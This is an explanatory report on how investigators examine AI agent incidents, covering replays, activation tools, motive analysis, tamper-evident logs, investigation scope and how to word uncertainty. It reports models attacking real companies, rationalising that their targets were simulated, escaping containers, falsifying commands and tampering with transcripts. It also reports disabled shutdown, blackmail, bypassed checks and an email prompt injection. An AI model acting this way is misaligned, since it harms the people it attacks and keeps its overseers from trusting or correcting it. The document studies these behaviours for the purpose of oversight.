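The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had written during the attack that its target was a real company. It took action against the company in 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining action was only reading. A direct instruction that access was prohibited reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's behavior depended mainly on whether it thought it had permission.

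### Reading the model's internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in a paragraph of ordinary language, and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word. Both tools are useful only if they translate the activations correctly.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the second tool detected words of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The first tool indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called it simulated. To interpret the 19%, an investigator would need to know how often the tool indicates a real environment when the environment is simulated.

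The first tool also described 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (4%) as rationalizations, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing." Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the tool may only have been describing the text. The tool's descriptions can also include invented details. Anthropic considers these results weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

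Anthropic trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but these methods also depend most on the model's honesty. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the outputs and could not check them all by hand, so it has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

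### The UK institute's replays

In replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 kept attacking a software project's maintainer despite 16 edits to the summary of its earlier work. The researchers also asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test. About four edits were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

They then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK." Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). Such instructions normally appear in the prompt rather than in a summary of earlier work, so a model might follow them more reliably in ordinary use.

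Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would justify continuing.

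They consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task. A model that honestly believed it was in a simulation might also make mistakes in only one direction. But Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Its attacks are also hard to explain as honest mistakes when they occur in the same circumstances in which it says the attack would harm a real person.

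In a separate test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the six other models. When they did not go through with an attack, Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Claude Opus 5 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. An investigator who saw only that both models had stopped would not know that Mythos 5 might have continued if the attack had been easier.

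Anthropic's assessment of the UK incident is not fully independent confirmation, because Järviniemi and colleagues worked closely with the company and the two teams shared their findings.

### Why OpenAI's agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues could not run replays because they had no access to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so they relied mostly on what the agents had written. They had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on July 11, the busiest hour for joining, and tag every motive expressed in them.

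| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Each agent received 3.7 tags on average, so the table does not show which motives mattered most. The AI reviewers also chose one main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart. They had no time to inspect the classifications in detail and warn that some may be wrong. The AI reviewers also tended to take the agents' side, so they may have accepted the agents' explanations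 too readily.

The sample also leaves out agents that joined at other times, including those that started the attack. An agent that joins when hundreds of others are already involved may have different reasons from the agent that found the first credentials.

Only 21 agents received the tag for helping others, but elsewhere Wijk and colleagues describe this as a common motive on the message board. Some agents agreed to disable their own target programs so that others could learn from the result, even though this made them almost certain to fail their own tasks. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they did this. Investigators who assumed that each agent cared only about its own task would not have thought to look for this behavior.

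### When further testing finds a harmless explanation

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post that accompanies a research paper, calls this kind of work "model forensics". It distinguishes a mistake, in which a model causes harm without realizing it, from misalignment, in which the model knowingly violates the user's intent. It lists ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a more innocent explanation.

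In one case, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, although their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. The models were probably confused about which instruction to follow, even though their behavior looked like self-preservation. The behavior disappeared when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

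DeepSeek R1 did worse on a math test after reading in a document that a high score would affect whether it was deployed. It had often taken the document as an instruction to do badly, although it appeared to be hiding its ability. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a test in which it faced deletion. When researchers removed a sentence telling it to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18%, so the sentence explains much of the behavior but not all of it.

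The post also describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Researchers asked the model to add an automatic check to a program and save its work. The program already contained many errors, which made the check fail and blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, often after writing that fixing them would be a lot of work.

The model cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never told another person to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it wanted to hide its shortcut, it should have chosen a narrower review more often after cheating, but it did not. They concluded that the model was avoiding work but found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer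 would disapprove. They acknowledge that the last result could have other explanations, such as the model suspecting that it was being tested.

The researchers chose the ten cases to show that alarming behavior can be harmless, so the cases do not measure how often it is. Some of them are also only arguably harmless. In one, Claude Mythos Preview gave more weight to finishing a user's task than to avoiding risk, and Anthropic classifies much the same tendency in Mythos 5 as misalignment. Investigators can avoid arguing over the label by reporting what the model did, what evidence it had, and which changes made it stop.

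### Tests with a planted objective

Nobody knows the true objective in a real incident, so researchers have tested these methods on models they trained to have a known objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They gave it invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of the flaws and avoid revealing its objective.

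Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to investigate. Three of them could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. With so few teams, the experiment can't show how much each kind of access contributed. The training data was especially direct evidence because it contained the documents describing the flaws. Investigators may not find anything so explicit for an objective that arose by accident.

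AI agents have done worse at the same test. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. This rose to 42% when another agent combined the results of many separate investigations.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. An AI investigator did best with tools that needed only the model's replies, though tools for reading the model's internal workings sometimes helped. Models that had learned their behavior from documents were easier to investigate than those that had learned it from examples, so the 2025 experiment, which relied heavily on documents, may have been a relatively easy case.

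The investigators in all these experiments also knew there was probably something to find, and they could look for it in as many conversations as they liked. An objective that affects a model's behavior only in rare circumstances would be harder to discover after an incident.

### Whether the models had a goal beyond their task

Anthropic says it found no evidence in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. To judge this claim, an investigator has to consider what a model with another goal might have done, such as copying itself to an outside machine, keeping credentials the task didn't require, carrying on after finding the flag, or choosing to continue when it had an acceptable way to stop.

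By these standards, the known actions support Anthropic's statement. Mythos 5 searched for money to get a phone number, which it needed to register an email address and publish the package. The search looks suspicious in isolation. But Mythos 5's run timed out before it found the flag, so nobody saw what it would have done afterwards.

The best evidence concerns the internal research model, which began attacking other systems after its target had shut down. Anthropic replayed the run with new instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if a fault made it impossible. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown. A model that was using the task as an excuse to break into systems would have had a reason to continue. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also repeatedly tried to give up its task. But neither result is much help in understanding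 Mythos 5, the model that worries Anthropic most.

Anthropic's statement also does not cover the UK incident, in which one agent left instructions for reusing its GitHub accounts. These could help later runs but not its own. The agent may only have been trying to get the same test solved, but investigators should try to explain actions like this before ruling out a wider goal.

A model that concealed its reasoning would weaken most of this evidence, because its chain of thought and its answers could support a false explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that investigators get their first ideas about a model's motives from its chain of thought, so without it they might not know what to test. Replays would still work if the model could not tell them from real events, but that is becoming less certain. In the UK institute's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of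 runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays of the incident because it so often suspected a simulation. Investigators could still read the model's activations, but that method gave the weakest results for Mythos 5.

Suppose investigators think there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their methods would reveal such a goal half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2.6%. If the model conceals its reasoning so well that the methods would reveal the goal only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

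Mythos 5 does not seem to have concealed its reasoning that thoroughly, since it wrote openly that its plan might be a real attack. OpenAI's agents also wrote openly about cheating. Investigators can still look for other goals without relying on what a model writes. They can list the goals that would fit its known actions, work out what else each goal would have led it to do, and check the systems it could reach for traces of those actions. For example, if Mythos 5's goal had been lasting access to the security company, it might have created a new account there, and investigators could look for that account in the company's own records.

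## Securing records and access before an incident

Investigators could look for an account that Mythos 5 had created at the security company only if the company had kept its records. Nobody can create a missing log afterward, so the people who run AI agents largely decide in advance how much anyone can learn about those agents.

### What has to exist beforehand

A developer needs a register of every agent run, with a separate entry for each subagent. The system that launches the runs should write the entry before the agent takes its first action, and the agent should have no access to the register. Each entry should give the model version, the test environment and its network access, the transcript location, the start and end times, and the reason the run ended. Investigators can then check the register against the transcripts they have and identify any missing transcripts. Anthropic had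 to assemble its list of runs afterwards, and the list left out the set that contained the fourth incident.

The reason an agent stopped can matter as much as when it stopped. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on OpenAI's message board stopped at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that an AI reviewer had picked out as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were gone. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them but don't know, and a register that recorded why each agent stopped could have settled the question.

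A developer also has to record actions somewhere the agent can't reach. OpenAI's agents falsified commands by breaking out of their containers and replacing part of the software that carries out tool calls, so they could also have altered a log written by that software. The computer that hosts the container is a safer place for the log, and a separate machine that receives each entry immediately is safer still.

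Another organization, or at least a team with its own administrators, should keep the network records. By July 19, agents had administrator control of the computer cluster that ran OpenAI's package store. OpenAI copied the message board a day later, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that agents had changed the board on the 19th. Hourly copies held elsewhere would have removed most of that doubt.

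The remaining requirements are an accurate time for every action and a copy of the model that investigators can still run, and OpenAI's investigators had neither.

### How a log can reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect whether anyone has changed an entry after it was written. Each entry has a fingerprint, called a hash, like those used to recognize copies of a file. Each hash depends on both the entry and the previous hash, so the entries form a chain.

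In a toy version, the number for each entry in the accounting office's computer log is its time on a 24-hour clock. Each new fingerprint is the previous one multiplied by 7, plus the new entry's number, with only the last three digits kept.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Log-in at 23:40 | 0 × 7 + 2340 = 2340 | 340 |
| Print job at 23:42 | 340 × 7 + 2342 = 4722 | 722 |
| Log-out at 23:55 | 722 × 7 + 2355 = 7409 | 409 |

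If the burglar changes the log-in to 16:40, the three fingerprints become 640, 822 and 109. If she deletes the print job instead, the last fingerprint becomes 735. Anyone who knows that the last fingerprint should be 409 can see that the log has changed, even without knowing the original entries.

She can easily get around this toy function by also moving the print job to 22:42, which makes its fingerprint 722 again, so the log still ends in 409. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

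But a burglar who controls the computer could change an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint and store the new ones. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed this in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) by adding a secret key that keeps changing. Before logging starts, the office gives a copy of the first key to an outsider, such as its alarm company. The computer seals the first entry with that key, uses a function that nobody can reverse to turn it into the second key, and then erases the first. It repeats these steps for each new entry.

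After three entries, the computer holds only the fourth key. A burglar who takes control at 23:56 can't calculate the earlier keys from it, so she can't change the first three entries and give them valid seals. The alarm company can calculate every key from the first one and check all the seals.

She can still write whatever she likes from the fourth entry onward. She can also delete every entry after the log-in, which would keep its genuine seal. She couldn't add anything after it without the second key, so the log would stop at 23:40. The alarm company would notice this if the computer normally wrote an entry every minute.

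Outside witnesses make the log harder to cut or rewrite. The computer sends them the log's latest fingerprint at short intervals, and once the alarm company has received 409, a version of the log that ends in 109 will fail the check. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed a system for logs whose keeper nobody trusts. The keeper must be able to prove that a given entry is still in the log, and that today's log only adds to the one a witness saw earlier. They arranged the fingerprints in a tree instead of a single chain. To prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, a chain might need 800 megabytes, while their prototype needed three kilobytes. The witnesses also have to compare what they received, or the keeper could show each of them a different log.

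An outside investigator is in much the same position toward an AI developer. Fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the transcripts behind them, so a developer could send one every hour to a regulator or an evaluation group without giving away any secrets. If an incident came to light months later, the developer could show that nobody had edited the transcripts since their fingerprints were sent.

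### What a perfect chain leaves open

These methods can show that nobody changed the entries after the computer sealed them, but not that every event produced an entry or that each entry was true when the computer wrote it. If the computer had never logged the print job, the chain from the log-in to the log-out would still be intact. If the burglar used the receptionist's password, the computer would record the receptionist as the user and seal that false entry.

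Wijk and colleagues could not fully rule out that an agent at OpenAI had rewritten earlier transcript entries. Sealed transcripts could have settled this, but they would not have prevented the falsified commands, which were already false when they reached the transcript.

The agents had a similar problem. On July 13, after one of them accidentally posted under another's name, they started signing messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but nothing earlier proved who that was. One agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Investigators can make the same mistake by trusting a log's seals without testing them.

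### What developers should keep, and what OpenAI had

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters and the code that passes commands to tools. Each record should include a time, a session identifier and an identifier for the model or component. Developers should also record the errors that tools return, how the agent got access to each tool, and the tool's state before and after use. For each new model version, they should record what changed in its training and in the software around it.

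One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An attacker could extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public information does not show whether Copilot misidentified the instructions as the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures need different fixes, and the model's reasoning text might have shown which one occurred.

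OpenAI's records met some of these requests and not others:

| What Ezell and colleagues ask for | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Unredacted, for about 1,300 runs |
| Complete inputs and outputs | Transcripts with gaps, some of which ended early |
| A time for each record | Approximate start and end times for each run |
| Details of the model's training | Outside the agreed scope |
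| Access to the same model version | No access to the main model |

The reasoning text was the most valuable item on the list, and many outside investigators would not have access to it. An append-only log would have prevented some of the gaps by keeping the activity that container resets erased and recording each reset as an event.

The missing times are harder to excuse, because a timestamp takes up only a few bytes and OpenAI could look up exact times for the 20 actions it checked. The investigators could estimate the rest partly because the agents had internet access they were not supposed to have, and often learned the time from it. An agent that stayed inside its test environment would have left fewer such clues.

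### The model that nobody could run

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model." OpenAI says it did not intend the model for production. After the incident, the company says, "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access."

This meant that nobody outside OpenAI could use replays, the most informative kind of test, to examine HPIM's stated motives or check whether a planned remedy would have stopped it. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its own incidents partly because of what Mythos 5 did in replays.

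OpenAI had good reason to be cautious, since the model might escape again and anyone who stole it could run it without restrictions. But OpenAI encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so the company can presumably make it available again.

Before an incident, a developer could prepare a safer way to study the model afterward. It could encrypt the model and split the key with an outside body, so that neither could run it alone. It could then run the model only in simulations like the UK institute's replays, on machines with no outside connection, and let researchers see only text. The model might suspect a simulation, which would weaken the results, and some risk of escape or theft would remain. But if a model has already attacked a real company, never finding out why is also a risk, because the developer may train its successor in the same way.

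Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators need the same model version and the same runtime environment, including settings such as the random seed. The developer should save the environment and settings with the encrypted model file and check from time to time that the model still runs.

### Who sets the terms of an outside investigation

METR published the proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on July 28, 2026. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes.

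The agreement that METR and Redwood Research reached with OpenAI the next day was much narrower. It allowed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to the misconduct?

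OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behavior. It also excluded the full extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The period started on June 26 because, OpenAI said, a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day, and it ended on July 13, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had no mandate to check whether a model had gained that access earlier, and they were not asked whether agents had used the board to attack anyone else for unrelated reasons. So however well they worked, they could not have established everything that OpenAI's agents had done.

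On August 3, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed list of what they would need to be confident they had seen all relevant activity, and offered to continue without it if they could state the limitation. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that reconstructing the full set would take substantial extra time. On August 14, after the investigators had used their draft to warn of the gaps, OpenAI agreed to provide most of a revised list. The freedom to describe the limits of their evidence may have helped the investigators as much as any promise of access. A register of runs would have made the original request much easier to meet.

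METR's agreement with Anthropic has broader terms and an initial period of eight weeks, compared with the two days OpenAI initially planned. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

### Whether the OpenAI investigation was independent

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the report paraphrases some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

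Critics said nobody should call the investigation independent. The company under investigation had chosen the dates and the questions and supplied the evidence, and it could remove material before publication. It could also choose not to invite the same investigators next time. One critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned that agents had been coordinating before the period their transcripts covered.

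Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. These concerns affected their judgment during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free. They answered the complaint about earlier transcripts by pointing out that the causes of the behavior were outside their scope.

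That answer is accurate, but it also supports the critics, since OpenAI had agreed to the scope. The critics are less convincing when they suggest that the report merely served the company. It disclosed that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that agents had tampered with their transcripts, neither of which was flattering. It also opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important without describing what was missing. Readers have reason to trust the report's account of the events it covers, but they can't take the absence of other events as evidence that none occurred, because the company decided where the investigators would look.

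### What an air accident board can do

When an airliner crashes, federal law lets investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) enter the site, take control of the wreckage, inspect company records and compel people to testify, all without the companies' permission. The Board decides which questions to ask. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts and can propose findings, but the Board keeps their lawyers off the investigation and writes the conclusions itself. It must protect trade secrets, but it can publish one if safety requires it, after hearing the company's objections.

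Two other rules matter as much as these powers. Airlines must carry flight recorders, and after an accident they must preserve the wreckage and all relevant records until the Board takes custody of them. Courts may not use the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage AI developers from documenting incidents at all.

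Legal powers can't recover a record that has been overwritten or was never made. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the event. The NTSB also asked Boeing for the paperwork from when workers had removed the panel at the factory, but the workers had never made the required record.

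### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains similar duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the transcript by then.

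Article 73 normally requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This resembles the rule on preserving wreckage, but it permits alterations once the authorities know.

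None of these duties applied when the 2026 incidents happened. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act generally exempts testing before a system reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test that reaches the real internet by accident would count as taking place in real-world conditions.

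Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and asks companies to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. However, incident documentation is not the same as the raw logs. When Ezell and colleagues examined a draft of the code in 2025, the EU had not yet explained what information a root cause analysis should be based on.

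California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, usually within 15 days. The law defines these mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. General rules of evidence may matter more, though they protect only records that already exist. A company that can foresee a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

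### What keeping everything would cost

Storing transcripts is cheap. A transcript of three million tokens takes up about 12 megabytes. If all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned were that long, storing them would take 5.8 million gigabytes and cost about $115,000 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Most are far shorter, so the real cost would be much lower. Analyzing transcripts costs far more than storing them. Complete copies of network traffic or of a container's disk can easily be a thousand times larger than a transcript. For most runs, a developer could record only the time, destination and size of each connection, and keep full copies only for hacking tests and other risky work.

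Privacy is a bigger obstacle when the agents work for customers. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They recommend that developers likewise set a default period, be able to extend it for an investigation, and store records longer when agents handle money or other sensitive matters. Some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting who can have such an agreement.

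Tests involve fewer customers, but their transcripts can still contain personal data. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk. A developer that keeps such a transcript as evidence may also be keeping stolen information about people who have never dealt with the developer. European privacy law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

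A tamper-evident log can allow deletion. In the toy chain, the office could erase the text of the print job, including the client's name, and keep only its number, 2342. Anyone could still calculate that the log ends in 409. Crosby and Wallach designed their system so that a keeper could delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it had deleted nothing else. Investigators would lose the deleted contents but would still know that an entry had existed.

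Trade secrets are harder to reconcile with outside scrutiny. OpenAI removed details of how often containers reset, the size of the agents' budgets, and how the investigators had estimated some of the lost activity. Wijk and colleagues did not consider the details about resets important for understanding the incident, but a reader can't check that judgment. Developers could instead give the full evidence to a small group that must keep it confidential but may publish its conclusions. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise for this role, and that a closed group needs some way to answer to the public. For example, a second group that the developer has not chosen could examine the same evidence and publish any disagreement.

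## Stating how confident the investigators are

The investigators eventually have to tell the owner of the accounting office how likely it is that they missed something. They can get a rough figure by estimating how often they would miss a further action in each of the four ways.

Suppose the investigators think a further action has a 95% chance of being inside the search frame. If it is, there is a 95% chance that something recorded it, then a 99% chance that the record is still intact, and then an 81% chance that they would recognize it. Each figure applies only to actions that got past the earlier steps, so the investigators can multiply them. The chance that they would find the action is therefore 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.81, or about 72%.

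Investigators also need a starting estimate of the chance that a further action exists, say 20%. Out of 1,000 such investigations, 200 would have one. The search would find it in 144 of them and miss it in 56. The search would also find nothing in the 800 investigations without a further action, so 56 of the 856 searches that found nothing, or about 6.5%, would have missed something.

These numbers are illustrations. In a real case, investigators could base the second number on a comparison of two records, as Wijk and colleagues did with the message board, and the fourth on planted traces. The other two usually depend on judgment. In this example, raising the chance of recognition from 81% to 95% would lower the remaining doubt from 6.5% to 3.6%, while making every record tamper-proof would lower it only to 6.3%. The starting estimate matters more than either change. If it were 50%, the same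 clean search would leave a 22% chance of a further action.

### When concealment affects several steps

An intruder who controls a server can switch off one log, delete entries from another and do everything else under an employee's name. This lowers three of the four figures. Suppose they fall to 70% for recording, 80% for an intact record and 56% for recognition. The search would then find the action only about 30% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the chance that it exists only from 20% to about 15%. Investigators who allowed for concealment only in the recognition figure would expect to find the action half the time and, after finding nothing, would put the chance that it exists at 11%.

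Multiplying overall averages can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Suppose two steps fail for the same fifth of actions because one intruder defeated both. The search finds 80% of actions, but multiplying 80% by 80% gives 64%.

It is safer to calculate separately for open and concealed actions and then add the results. If 150 of the 200 further actions are open and 50 are concealed, the search misses 42 open actions and 35 concealed ones. The chance that a further action remains after a clean search is then 77 out of 877, or about 9%. Concealed actions, a quarter of the total, make up nearly half of those missed.

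Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, had the same difficulty with a single entry in a web server's log. The clock might have been wrong, the address might not have been the attacker's, and the attacker could have forged the entry. Casey could not see how to combine these uncertainties, so he called the problem "effectively indeterminate" and proposed a scale based on judgment instead.

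### Grading the records

| Level | Evidence | How to describe it |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable, for example because of missing entries or signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but inconclusive or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
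| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent sources that agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

Casey knew of no digital evidence that reached C6.

The grades apply to data, not conclusions, since people can draw a false conclusion from a reliable log. To claim they had found everything, investigators would have to grade every record they used to rule something out. Without other evidence, the log-in records used to rule out five PCs at the accounting office are C2 at best, because an intruder with the helpdesk account could have edited them. If the internet provider's records showed data leaving one of those PCs at a time when its own log was empty, that log would drop to C1.

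*Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025) uses a newer version of the scale, which grades the evidence in light of each competing explanation. For a search that finds nothing, Casey lists three explanations to compare, including an accident and anti-forensics. An empty log might therefore get a high grade as evidence that nothing happened if it came from a protected machine, but a low grade if the intruder controlled the machine.

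### Putting the probability into words

US intelligence agencies learned to be careful with such wording after a costly failure. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required regular checks on whether analysts express uncertainty properly. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the agencies, ties each phrase to a range:

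| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, "very unlikely" describes both a 6.5% and a 15% chance that the investigators missed something. An owner might well act differently on those two numbers, so investigators should give the number as well as the phrase.

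ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence, and forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. Confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. The investigators at the accounting office could write: "It is very unlikely (about 6.5%) that the agent took a further action we have not found. We have low confidence in this estimate, because we tested our search on only 20 planted traces." If they later tested the search on 500 planted traces and got the same result, they would keep the first sentence and report higher confidence in the second.

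ODNI also requires analysts to identify findings that would change their judgment and to explain how a new judgment differs from the one they published before. Both requirements would suit incident reports.

### What "reasonable assurance" requires

Auditors make a similar claim when they say a company's accounts contain no serious errors. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the body that regulates auditors of US public companies, requires "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty. Auditors get it by reducing audit risk, the risk of approving accounts that are seriously wrong, to an "appropriately low level." According to an earlier PCAOB text, absolute assurance is impossible, partly because people who commit fraud conceal it, often by colluding or falsifying documents.

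An older American formula calculated audit risk by multiplying the chance that the accounts contain a serious error by the chances that three layers of checking all miss it. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, showed why this is misleading once the audit is over. In his example, the three layers miss an error 30%, 40% and 25% of the time, so together they miss 3%. If the chance of an error was 75% before the audit, the formula gives a risk of 2.25%. But that is a share of all accounts, including those that failed the audit. The auditor should look only at accounts that passed, and among those the chance of an error is 8.3%. Even if the auditor knew that an error existed, the formula would give a risk of only 3%.

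Leslie's corrected formula is the same calculation used for the accounting office. The older formula would have given 5.6% instead of 6.5%. The gap is small because the starting estimate was low, but it grows quickly when investigators have good reason to think something is still hidden.

Investigators can also use the corrected formula in reverse, to work out how good a search has to be. To bring the chance of a further action down to 5%, they need a search that catches 79% of such actions if they initially put that chance at 20%, or 95% if they put it at 50%. They also have to decide, as auditors do, how serious an error must be to count.

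Investigators could adopt two rules from PCAOB's *AS 2315* almost unchanged. First, auditors can't find missing entries by checking the entries that exist. To look for unrecorded sales, they start from shipping documents, much as Wijk and colleagues started from messages to find gaps in the transcripts. Second, when auditors can't examine some items, perhaps because a document is missing, they ask whether their conclusion would still hold if all those items were wrong. If it would not, they have to consider other ways of checking. Somebody reinstalled one PC at the accounting office and erased its logs, so the investigators should assume the intruder used it and check whether their conclusion still holds.

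### How organizations word their claims

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) distinguishes "I found none of the material", which is a fact, from "None of the material was present", which may not be. The Regulator's *Development of Evaluative Opinions* (2021) makes the same distinction for a phone examination. An examiner who writes that two men did not communicate knows only that the tools found no communication between them, and is making an inference about how good the tools are.

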